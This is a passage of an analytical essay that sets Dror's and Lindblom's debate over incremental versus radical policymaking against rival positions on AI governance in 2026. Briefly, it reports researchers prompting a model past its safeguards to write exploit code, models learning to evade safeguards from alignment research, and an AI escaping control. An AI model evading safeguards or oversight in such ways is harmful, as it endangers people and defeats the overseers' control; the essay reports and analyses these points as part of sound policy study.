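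3. Make a preliminary estimate of results, and decide whether to minimise risk or to innovate.
4. To minimise risk, use successive limited comparisons. To innovate, set a cut-off for tracing possible results and identify the main ones, using available knowledge and intuition.
5. Test the policy by whether analysts agree on it after a full and frank discussion of the earlier steps.

Officials should also decide consciously whether the problem is important enough to deserve more thorough analysis, and agencies should learn systematically from results.

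On the low-risk branch, officials arrive at Lindblom's method by choice, after they have looked for something better, whereas Lindblom's administrators start there.

Dror gave a large role to what he called extrarational processes, such as intuitive judgement, the overall impression that comes from immersion in a situation, and the invention of new options. He thought these processes improved decisions in their own right and did not merely fill gaps in the analysis. He also thought agencies could strengthen them through methods such as case discussions and brainstorming.

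The best-known rival compromise is Etzioni's mixed scanning, in which decision-makers survey the whole field roughly and then study in detail only the parts that seem to deserve it. It builds on his distinction between fundamental and incremental decisions.

### The steps applied to a cancer test

Suppose a company develops a blood test that detects several cancers before people feel ill, and a health ministry has to decide whether to offer it. The ministry first has to state its goals. Officials might choose fewer cancer deaths as their main objective rather than more early diagnoses, which are easy to count but don't benefit patients whom early treatment cannot help. They would also want to spare healthy people needless biopsies and limit the cost.

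Two obvious options are leaving the test to private clinics and adding it to existing screening for people over 50. A deliberate search might turn up others. The ministry could offer the test only to people with a family history of cancer. It could also draw lots to decide which people over 50 to invite first, and then compare them with those still waiting.

The preliminary estimate comes next. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 people tested have cancer, and the test finds half of them but also gives a false alarm to 1 per cent of the other 99,000. It produces 500 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about two in three people with a positive result do not have cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the 500 will live longer because of the test.

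A ministry that wants to minimise risk works as Lindblom recommended. It offers the blood test in a few clinics, compares an age limit of 50 with one of 60, and extends or drops the scheme as results come in. A ministry that prefers to innovate might replace several older screening programmes with the test. It could trace the consequences for only ten years, concentrating on deaths, the demand for scans and the loss of the older programmes. Where it had no data, it would rely on specialists' judgement. In both cases the analysts argue through the whole matter before anyone treats their agreement as a sign that the policy is good.

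The search for options is the most valuable step here, because officials who only adjusted existing screening might never have thought of drawing lots, which would give them better evidence than either of the obvious options. The choice between caution and innovation is the weakest step, because officials base it on a preliminary estimate, when they know least, and Dror gave no rule for making it.

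Lindblom would question whether officials could have the knowledge Dror's model requires. The model requires far less than the rational-comprehensive ideal, because officials do not have to list every option or trace every consequence. Its low-risk branch requires little more than Lindblom's method does, except that officials must also clarify their values, which Lindblom thought they could do only by comparing actual policies. But the innovative branch requires officials to predict the main results of a large change, which Lindblom thought no one knew enough to do.

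Dror proposed adding intuition to whatever knowledge exists. Cancer specialists may well have good intuitions about which patients are ill, because they have seen thousands of patients and learned how the cases turned out, but they have had no such practice in replacing a national screening system.

In 1979 Lindblom argued instead that people do not always have to understand a social problem to remedy it. Where analysis would be badly incomplete, he expected bargaining and other social interaction to do better. In the cancer case, hospitals, insurers and patients' groups might well agree through bargaining on who gets the test first, but bargaining would not establish whether the test saves lives. Lindblom also wrote that he had hoped to prompt his colleagues to find other strategies that did not rely on the impossible ideal of completeness. He said they had not done so, though Dror had published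 his model fifteen years earlier.

### Policy on how to make policy

In his 1968 book *Public Policymaking Reexamined*, Dror expanded the list of steps into a model with three stages and 18 phases. The first stage is metapolicymaking, or making policy on how to make policy. The second is policymaking in the ordinary sense. The third is post-policymaking, when governments carry out their policies and evaluate them. Feedback connects all three stages.

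Metapolicymaking has seven phases. A government works out its values, its picture of reality and its problems, then surveys and develops its resources. It designs the system that will make policy and redesigns it when necessary, divides problems, values and resources among the system's parts, and chooses a strategy. In the cancer example, the age limit for the test is policy, while metapolicy covers who assesses new medical tests, how much money they get and how much risk they may take.

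RAND's *A Book Review of Public Policymaking Re-examined* describes net output as the book's measure of policymaking. Net output is what policymaking achieves minus what it uses up, so an extra year of analysis has to be worth a year's delay. Dror compared society to a traveller in a wilderness, who needs some method for choosing a direction and has to change the method when the terrain changes. He did not think society faced a single choice between muddling through and the optimal model.

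Dror still doubted that governments could improve their methods one at a time, because he thought reforms had to reach a critical threshold. He called it a critical mass in the first version of his paper on the subject, from December 1968. If the health ministry sets up a planning unit while the treasury keeps adding a little to last year's budget, the unit's staff will soon learn to write plans that nobody uses, and planning becomes what Dror called an empty ritual.

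Dror thought that small reforms could also do harm, because a more efficient government carries out its foolish decisions more efficiently and loses the protection of its own slowness. He repeated the warning thirty years later, after advising a Latin American president for the United Nations. In his mission report, which appears in the Policy Studies Organization's *Proceedings No. 36* (2024), he praised the country's administrative reform but noted that such reforms tend to neglect the largest choices, and so risk implementing the wrong policies more effectively.

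Simple arithmetic supports part of the claim. Suppose a good proposal takes effect only if the analysts, the minister, the budget office and the agency in charge all handle it well, and each has an even chance of doing so. Then one good proposal in 16 succeeds. Raising the analysts' chance alone to 90 per cent increases this to about one in nine, while raising all four chances to 90 per cent increases it to about two in three.

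So reforms can be worth much more together than apart, but this calculation has no threshold, and better analysts help a little even on their own. There is a threshold only if the other parts of the system counteract a small reform, as the treasury does in the planning example. Dror described how that might happen but didn't measure how often it does. His claim is also hard to test, because supporters of a failed reform can always say it was too small.

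Dror argued that reformers can reach the critical mass without changing everything at once. Different combinations of reforms can have the same effect, so reformers can pick the ones that are politically possible. His ten illustrative proposals included special units to study past policies, protection for unconventional thinkers inside government, and sabbaticals in which legislators would travel or study. In a revised version, he added explicit metapolicymaking as an eleventh. He expected only modest gains, and wrote that an overall improvement of "ten per cent", in a loose qualitative sense, would be a tremendous achievement.

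There is little evidence that his proposals achieve even that. Dror expected reformers to "guestimate" the effects. In the Latin American report, he found that the president's staff was excellent but could improve. He based this finding on lectures, seminars and interviews, and admitted some hesitation because he might not have learned enough about the country.

In *Policymaking under Adversity* (1986), Dror argued that standard research methods had failed to uncover how governments make important decisions. If he was right, researchers would find it hard to compare his model with muddling through. In *Policy design*, Turnbull is sceptical of rational policy design in general, which he thinks appeals to academics more than it helps practitioners. He also says public managers can use it to make their actions look legitimate, which is similar to Dror's worry about empty ritual.

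### Gambling without odds

*政策科学における新しい考え方* ("New Ways of Thinking in Policy Science"; Saito, Ogino and colleagues, 1981) summarises what Dror said when he lectured in Japan in December 1980. By then he was concerned about "ultrachange", his term for change that follows no recognisable pattern. All forecasting relies on some continuity between past and future, so forecasts fail when ultrachange occurs, and better organisation cannot remove this difficulty.

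Dror illustrated this with a tennis ball. The ball bounces in a basket but its movements are easy to predict, and it keeps rolling on a table the way someone pushes it. In a position he called metastable, the slightest push sets it moving and nobody can tell which way it will go or how far. He thought more and more situations were becoming like this, and gave Iran as an example.

In such conditions every decision is a gamble, which Dror called a fuzzy gamble because the gambler does not know the odds. People who bet on a fair die know that each of its six faces is equally likely and what each pays. They can work out the average return and will come close to it over many throws. In a fuzzy gamble, the die may have faces that nobody has seen, the prizes are unclear, and the rules may change during the game. Governments also make many of their largest choices only once, so good and bad luck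 cannot even out.

Dror separated two kinds of ignorance that operations researchers usually treated as one. Officials may know what could happen but not how likely each outcome is, or they may not know what could happen. He said that Iran might get a military or a communist government after Ayatollah Khomeini, and nobody could give the odds, but the outcome might also be something nobody had imagined. Another cleric succeeded Khomeini in 1989, and the Islamic Republic continued.

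For cases in which officials can list the possible futures, Dror used a small table.

| | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | Good | Bad | Bad |
| **Option 2** | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **Option 3** | Bad | Bad | Good |
| **Option 4** | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Dror dismissed as nonsense the common habit among officials of planning only for the future they regard as normal. He also rejected assigning subjective probabilities to possible futures and then planning for the most likely one. He wanted officials to admit that they did not know the odds and to decide how much risk they were willing to take. Officials who accept the risk can use the maximax rule, which compares only the best result of each option, and choose option 1, 2 or 3. Those who want safety can use the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst result, and choose option 4.

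Dror was probably too strict about probabilities, because even rough ones can help. If a good result is worth 10, a fair one 4 and a bad one −5, option 1 has a higher average value than option 4 only if future A has more than a 60 per cent chance. Officials who cannot give exact odds may still be confident that no single future is that likely. If they care about the average, that is enough for them to choose option 4.

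The table does not help with futures that nobody can list. Dror's only proposal for those was to learn faster, with crisis management as the extreme form. He also told analysts to keep lists of unlikely events with serious consequences, because at least one of them may be likely to occur even if each is unlikely on its own. If 20 independent dangers each have a 5 per cent chance of occurring in a decade, the chance of at least one occurring is about 64 per cent.

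Dror had also become more careful about intuition. He still thought experienced people could grasp a complicated situation intuitively, but he said that intuition distorts uncertainty and that organisations dislike uncertainty so much that they replace it with false confidence. This weakens the innovative branch of his 1964 model, in which officials use intuition to help predict the results of a large change.

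### Bold, cautious or hedged

Seeing policymaking as fuzzy gambling removes one defence of inertia, because officials who carry on as before are gambling too. It does not make bold moves safer, and in 1980 Dror left the choice between maximax and maximin to the officials' values. The Policy Studies Organization also printed the syllabus of a workshop he designed for senior advisers. It calls for them to choose a way of deciding that suits the situation, anywhere between incrementalism and "break-out radicalism".

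Option 4 in the table is a hedge, since it gives up the best results for a tolerable one in every future. To decide when to hedge under severe uncertainty, Ben-Haim's *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016) suggests ranking options by robustness, meaning how much surprise an option can withstand and still achieve the essential result. Option 4 is the most robust if a fair result is good enough. But if officials need a good result, it fails in all three futures, and they have to gamble on another option. How much to gamble therefore depends on how bad a "fair" result would be, which is close to Dror's earlier condition that results be satisfactory.

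Dror sounds much bolder in his last writings. In *Priming the Policy Strata for Fateful Choices*, he told his audience that "muddling through" would involve a lot of muddling but would not get through. By then he was mainly concerned with technologies such as engineered viruses and human enhancement. *Preventing Hell on Earth* (Dror, 2015) argues that most of the necessary adjustments had to be radical rather than incremental, and that avoiding terrible outcomes should come before other goals. In *Priming Political Leaders for Fateful Choices*, Dror leaned towards a ban on enhancement research that might affect the future of the species, and towards exploratory work from which people could learn quickly.

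These radical policies have a cautious purpose. A worldwide ban on a line of research would be a very large policy change, but it follows the logic of maximin because it gives up possible benefits to avoid the worst results. The 1964 model did not allow for such a policy, because in it officials who chose to minimise risk went straight to small steps. The later proposals separate the size of a policy change from its risk.

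Dror wanted a global authority, led at first by China and the United States, to enforce the rules, by force if necessary. This fits badly with his view of human nature. He counted the desire for power and superiority among humanity's most dangerous tendencies, and the leaders of a global authority would presumably share it. He asked for strict oversight but left its design largely open.

Dror did not expect governments to accept such changes willingly. According to the Policy Studies Organization, his book *For Rulers* (2017) predicted that resistance to change would continue until new crises made unthinkable measures compelling. His *Steering Human Evolution* (2020) went further and suggested that humanity might learn to change only through catastrophes. If so, the reforms would come too late to prevent any catastrophe that left no survivors.

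AI has a small place in this late work. In *Avant-Garde Politician*, Dror (2014) listed "quasi-intelligent robots" among the technologies transforming humanity. In 2015 he warned of autonomous killer robots and expected AI-equipped robots to leave most people without work. He also wrote that year that people were hotly debating AI's broader dangers, that it was far from clear what to do, and that AI could bring enormous benefits. He included AI in his general case for regulating dangerous technologies worldwide, but the specific prohibitions he discussed concerned human enhancement and cloning.

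## Who favours small steps for advanced AI, and who does not

Several writers on AI policy have taken up Dror's question without mentioning him or drawing on Lindblom. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from the history of earlier technologies that AI will change society gradually. Caleb Watney wants small decisions now and readiness for large ones later. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock reach a similar position from the history of regulating new technologies. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, however, expect change too fast for ordinary policymaking.

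### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for gradual rules is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build on them, and the adoption of those products, which is slow. Electric motors did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Organisations also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

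On this view, most benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so governments have time and many places to intervene, and can add rules as dangerous uses appear. After the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Most of the measures they list would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Others would help only if AI stays normal. For example, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give more people access to defensive tools and reduce the power of a few companies. But they would also make it harder to contain a superintelligence, an AI far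 beyond human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue such measures cautiously and stay ready to change course, but a government that changes its mind about open-weight models cannot recall the copies people have already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject policies based on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because there is no record of similar events or precise model from which to calculate the probability. They call for policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Dror also distrusted subjective probabilities.

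The journalist Derek Thompson called Kapoor and Narayanan's essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI he had seen, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He accepted its account of jobs and growth but not of danger. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They conceded that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society prepares.

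They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They object mainly to nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to prevent misuse this way would have to keep adding restrictions. They recall that the US government once treated encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking, as a dangerous export and investigated a programmer for releasing it.

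The same essay concedes that resilience needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and that the American record so far is "underwhelming". Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on measures supported by people who disagree about AI's future, such as audits and transparency rules. They blame decades of accumulating veto points and excessive procedure. Lindblom blamed vetoes too, but he expected modest proposals to get past them more often, and these proposals have stalled despite support from both sides.

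A related defence of gradualism favours spreading rule-making across many bodies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* dismisses hopes for a single global system and predicts that governance will develop where organisations use AI, such as in banks' credit decisions, drug laboratories and hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly favour several regulators, ideally competing, over one in charge of everything. Both ideas resemble Lindblom's partisan mutual adjustment and share its weakness. A bank regulator may understand credit scoring very well but have no authority over a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

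Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis over time. In September 2025, a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan making the same point and adding that safety requires no extraordinary steps such as a pause. By July 2026 he was more conditional, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

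In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that adapting to advanced AI would take "dramatic institutional change". They still expect society to change slowly, but they no longer seem to think that slow changes to government will be enough.

### Small steps towards a large one

In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), Watney, who heads public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, doubts that any single breakthrough, law or treaty will settle how AI turns out. One of his reasons is that experts keep changing their minds about what is safe. Two or three years earlier, safety researchers generally wanted developers to train models on text that included research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The emerging view is that models can learn from this text to evade the safeguards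 it describes. If a government had made the earlier advice compulsory, it would now be enforcing a mistake.

The title comes from an essay von Neumann published in 1955, four years before Lindblom's article. Von Neumann considered banning dangerous technologies and abolishing war, dismissed both, and put his trust in small opportunistic measures. The standard in his phrase is stricter than Lindblom's, because Lindblom allowed for repeated errors. A long sequence of decisions that all have to be correct is a fragile safeguard. Watney comes closer to Lindblom when he asks for institutions that keep mistakes fixable.

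Watney does not expect policy to keep moving in small steps, and he says that "wise and capable should not be confused with staid and incrementalist". Political scientists use the term "punctuated equilibrium" for long periods of little change broken by sudden bursts. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States created NASA, the research agency DARPA and a national education programme within a year. Watney thinks a cyberattack, a child safety crisis or a leap by a Chinese laboratory could have a similar effect on AI policy, and that the laws passed afterwards would matter much more than the adjustments before them. He sees the immediate task as having tested proposals and competent people ready. His small steps therefore prepare for a large one, as Etzioni said many incremental decisions do.

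Several of his proposals would help a government search more widely for policies. He suggests founding two or three organisations with the same mission and different methods, as DARPA does with rival technical projects. This resembles restarting a local search from several points and is far cheaper than trying several national policies at once. He also wants an independent body to investigate AI accidents and near misses, which would address the weak monitoring that Lindblom admitted was present in most incremental politics.

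Watney's most telling example is a small step that nobody has taken. He estimates that about $84 million a year would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, carry out its part of President Trump's own AI plan. He sees essentially no downside to this funding, and blames inertia, other priorities and a lack of political interest for the failure to provide it. Removing vetoes would do little about these causes, so Dror's explanation of inertia fits this case better than Lindblom's.

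Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the more systematic case for preparation. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, and LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), the institute's announcement of the essay, describes the aim as preserving the ability of democratic governments to make good decisions as circumstances change. They start from these assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that "transformative" AI, with effects at least on the scale of the industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
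2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks it will bring or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments have to start before they need it.

From these they conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well. Governments would protect employees who disclose dangers, fund testing, improve security against theft, recruit many more experts and require developers to report on their models. The word "radical" refers to the scale of the effort. They think governments should spend almost without limit on these measures, since even a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome would justify the money. At Watney's price for CAISI, a year's funding with a 5 per cent chance of doing any good would pay for itself if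 that good were worth $1.68 billion, which is very little compared with the value of an industrial revolution.

By the same reasoning, a small chance of preventing a catastrophe could justify almost any restriction on AI. Winter and Bullock avoid that conclusion by treating lost innovation as the only loss that matters, on the grounds that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. Someone who doubts that this record applies to AI could accept their arithmetic and still favour a ban.

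Like Dror's 1964 model, their proposal also leaves open when a government should stop preparing and act. They recommend rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, but don't settle which events should count. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, admits that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation imperative.

### The case that small steps cannot keep up

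MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI capable of speeding up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, about matters such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. If the century of progress took five years, 40 years' worth would happen while a law that needed two years was being passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask for early preparation, not a ban, so in practice they are close to Winter and Bullock. They differ mainly in how many unfamiliar problems they expect at once.

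Others reject learning from mistakes. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a report that proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks, including biological threats and a loss of human control. According to the report, failures could be too catastrophic and irreversible to learn from. If that is right, Lindblom's main defence of small steps does not apply to these risks, because the correction would come too late.

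Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that AI was moving much faster than the policy process was built to handle, according to the news site Public TV. He called for compulsory outside testing of models above a certain computing threshold and for government power to block or reverse their release, comparing this to the rules for aircraft. This would be a large step for AI policy, although governments have long experience with licensing and inspection.

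The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason* in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, which is closer to the incremental policymaking Lindblom described.

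*Reason* objected that the ban would criminalise AI already in use. A precursor list short enough to spare existing systems may miss the dangerous ones, while a longer list would extend a ban meant for future technology to present technology. Before the bill existed, Winter and Bullock had argued against such measures on other grounds. They said that restrictions in democracies would leave research to continue in authoritarian states, and that a treaty against frontier AI had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Lindblom had likewise called proposals far outside the existing range irrelevant.

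The Act is extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria because it restricts AI before the feared harm has occurred and burdens developers instead of the people who would misuse their products. But Congress would have to debate and pass it through normal lawmaking, so in that respect it is more democratic than an emergency order.

### How the positions fit Dror's conditions

None of these people discusses Dror's conditions, so the entries below are inferences from what they say about AI. In slides on the normal-technology argument, Narayanan answers a question about readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

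| | Satisfactory results | Continuity of problems | Continuity of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Narayanan and Kapoor** | Partly: "on track", but weak on resilience | Yes, unless a discontinuity comes | Mostly, if institutions reform |
| **Watney** | No | No: new capabilities will make assumptions obsolete | No: institutions must learn much faster |
| **Winter and Bullock** | Good enough to delay restrictions, but not preparation | Unknown | Only if agencies can update the rules |
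| **MacAskill and Moorhouse** | No: too little preparation | No: many new problems at once | No: decisions come too fast |
| **Supporters of the Act** | No | No: superintelligence is a new kind of danger | No: a ban and a new department are necessary |

In Watney's row, none of the three conditions is met, yet he recommends small steps for now. His position is consistent if those steps build the capacity to take larger ones.

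### Where they really part

The disagreement about present results is narrower than it first appears. Narayanan thinks preparation for catastrophe is on track, while Watney is "not at all confident" of that. But both want governments to have much more expertise and better information, and so do Winter and Bullock. They differ from the Act's supporters over whether a government can gain these by adding to present policy while companies continue to develop stronger models.

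Whether the problem will change in kind depends largely on recursive self-improvement. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests some tests. Continuity is the better description while simple trends still predict how well models perform, people still control how the systems improve, and schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years. Discontinuity becomes more likely if AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight, or if institutions are struggling within months. These tests are useful because the two sides could agree on them in advance. However, the tests may disagree with each other, since AI could transform research in a few laboratories while most workplaces changed slowly.

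Both sides reason from the fact that AI capabilities spread quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that restrictions on access will soon fail, so governments should strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. Supporters of a ban can infer that governments have to stop dangerous systems before anyone builds them. Strengthening targets fails if some attacks are too severe for any defence, and a ban fails if even one capable developer ignores it. Winter and Bullock worry more that rules will become outdated. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

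These writers all believe that early choices tend to stick, but they fear different choices. Winter and Bullock expect premature rules to be hard to remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can lock in categories that soon make no sense. Watney fears that an unprepared Congress will seize on whatever proposals are available after a shock. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about delay, because governments that neglect resilience now may later have to take more onerous and less effective measures. Winter and Bullock argue against a hasty law overriding state rules on AI by noting that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. That figure is also a reason not to wait, because a legislature that rarely acts may not act in time when the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock propose giving agencies flexible powers beforehand, which would somewhat reduce democratic control.

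The two sides disagree most deeply about reversibility, because each thinks the other's mistake would be permanent. Congress could end a pause by passing another law, as the US government eventually dropped its restrictions on encryption, but no law can bring back people killed in an attack or restore control over an AI that has escaped. Delay can also do lasting harm. Winter and Bullock believe excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and a pause that held back new medicines would also cause deaths.

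## Are the results of present AI policy good enough to build on?

Dror's condition of satisfactory results requires that small changes bring an acceptable rate of improvement. A poor policy can therefore meet this condition if small changes improve it quickly, and a decent policy that stops improving can fail it.

For AI, the answer depends partly on how the results are judged. Dror's wording covers policymakers and the social groups around them, so it matters whether officials and the public accept the results. The harm that AI actually causes should be assessed separately, because people can be content with a policy until it fails.

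### The rules so far

Most of the binding American rules written for frontier AI are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks. It also protects employees who report dangers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation.

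New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any of these developers. Fines of this size are unlikely to decide whether a company releases a major model, though bad publicity might.

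Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The three laws differ only a little, much as Lindblom would have recommended. New York shortened the reporting deadline from California's 15 days to three, and Illinois added auditors. But Lindblom also expected officials to learn from each step before taking the next. When Illinois adopted its law in July 2026, California's had been in force for about six months and New York's had not yet taken effect, so legislators had very few results to learn from.

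Federal AI policy relies mostly on developers' voluntary cooperation. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The government departed from this voluntary approach within two weeks.

### The federal response to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step yet to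 restrict access to the most advanced models.

The letter arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon and did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later connected the letter to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

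Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. In the opinion article *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026), John Bailey similarly wrote that the problem also existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025, but he cited no independent test.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity, while the Commerce Department kept the power to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it stops more harmless requests as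 well. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that lifting the order returned the market to where it had been before the government intervened. An incrementalist could find it reassuring that officials reversed a drastic step in 18 days, but others learned very little from the reversal. Bailey noted that by mid-July the government had not officially explained what triggered the order or why it ended. Other developers could not tell what kind of finding would lead to another ban, and future officials would have no public record to work from.

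The episode reflects badly on federal policy whether or not the order was justified. If Fable 5 was dangerous, the government found out only after the release, although Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks beforehand to test the safeguards. If it was no more dangerous than models already on sale, the government cut off its users for almost three weeks for little benefit. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

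### What officials and experts accept

Policymakers have shown some dissatisfaction by continuing to change the rules. European specialists stated theirs more directly, well before the events of 2026. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps experts' disagreements without pressing them to agree. They invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part. The panel included officials from the European Commission and Parliament, academics, and staff of think tanks and campaign groups.

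In the first round, 81 per cent of respondents expected AI to develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. In the second, 80 per cent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second, so a more balanced panel might have been less opposed to self-regulation.

Although these experts expected governments to fall behind, most favoured modest changes to the present system over abandoning it. When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act up to date, 84 per cent considered money and staff for enforcement important, and 78 per cent said the same of amendments through secondary legislation. They also leaned towards updating existing laws in areas such as health and transport before writing new ones for AI.

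The experts may have settled for modest remedies because they thought larger ones were out of reach. Although 86 per cent wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, only 28 per cent thought them likely. About half thought it desirable to restrict the largest models severely for safety, but only 9 per cent expected this within a few years. Lindblom would have advised officials not to spend time on such unlikely proposals, whereas Dror would have worried that experts who expect little will stop looking for ways to make better options possible.

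### What the public accepts

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of the adult US citizens it surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 per cent said about the right amount, and 8 per cent said too much. The survey questioned 1,330 people between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose "too little", as did 43 per cent of the people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country.

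A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May found similar attitudes. Seventy-seven per cent considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). When asked which should come first, 80 per cent chose protecting the public and 19 per cent promoting innovation.

Most Americans also doubt that their government can regulate AI well. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* draws on a survey of US adults conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. It found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Among Democrats the figure rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61. Between the two surveys the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican,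 so many people were probably judging the administration as much as its AI policy.

If the Annenberg and Pew samples both represent the same public, at least 32 per cent of Americans must think the government has done too little and also doubt its ability to do the job. Neither side of Dror's argument can easily claim their support, because they are unhappy with present policy but may not trust the government with a radical programme.

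Both surveys and the Fox News poll came before the June episode and the Illinois law, so public opinion may have changed since. They also do not show how much the dissatisfaction matters politically. One version of Dror's condition concerns the groups policymakers depend on, and under that version unhappy voters count only if officials could lose their support. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 per cent answered "about the same", a larger share than on any other issue. Many voters do not yet seem to see AI policy as a reason to choose one party over the other.

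### Whether dissatisfaction rules out small steps

The surveys measured which way people want policy to move, but not how far. Someone who wants one more inspection a year and someone who wants a ban on advanced AI can both tell a pollster that the government has done too little. Dror's condition also depends on how quickly small changes would get policy to where people want it.

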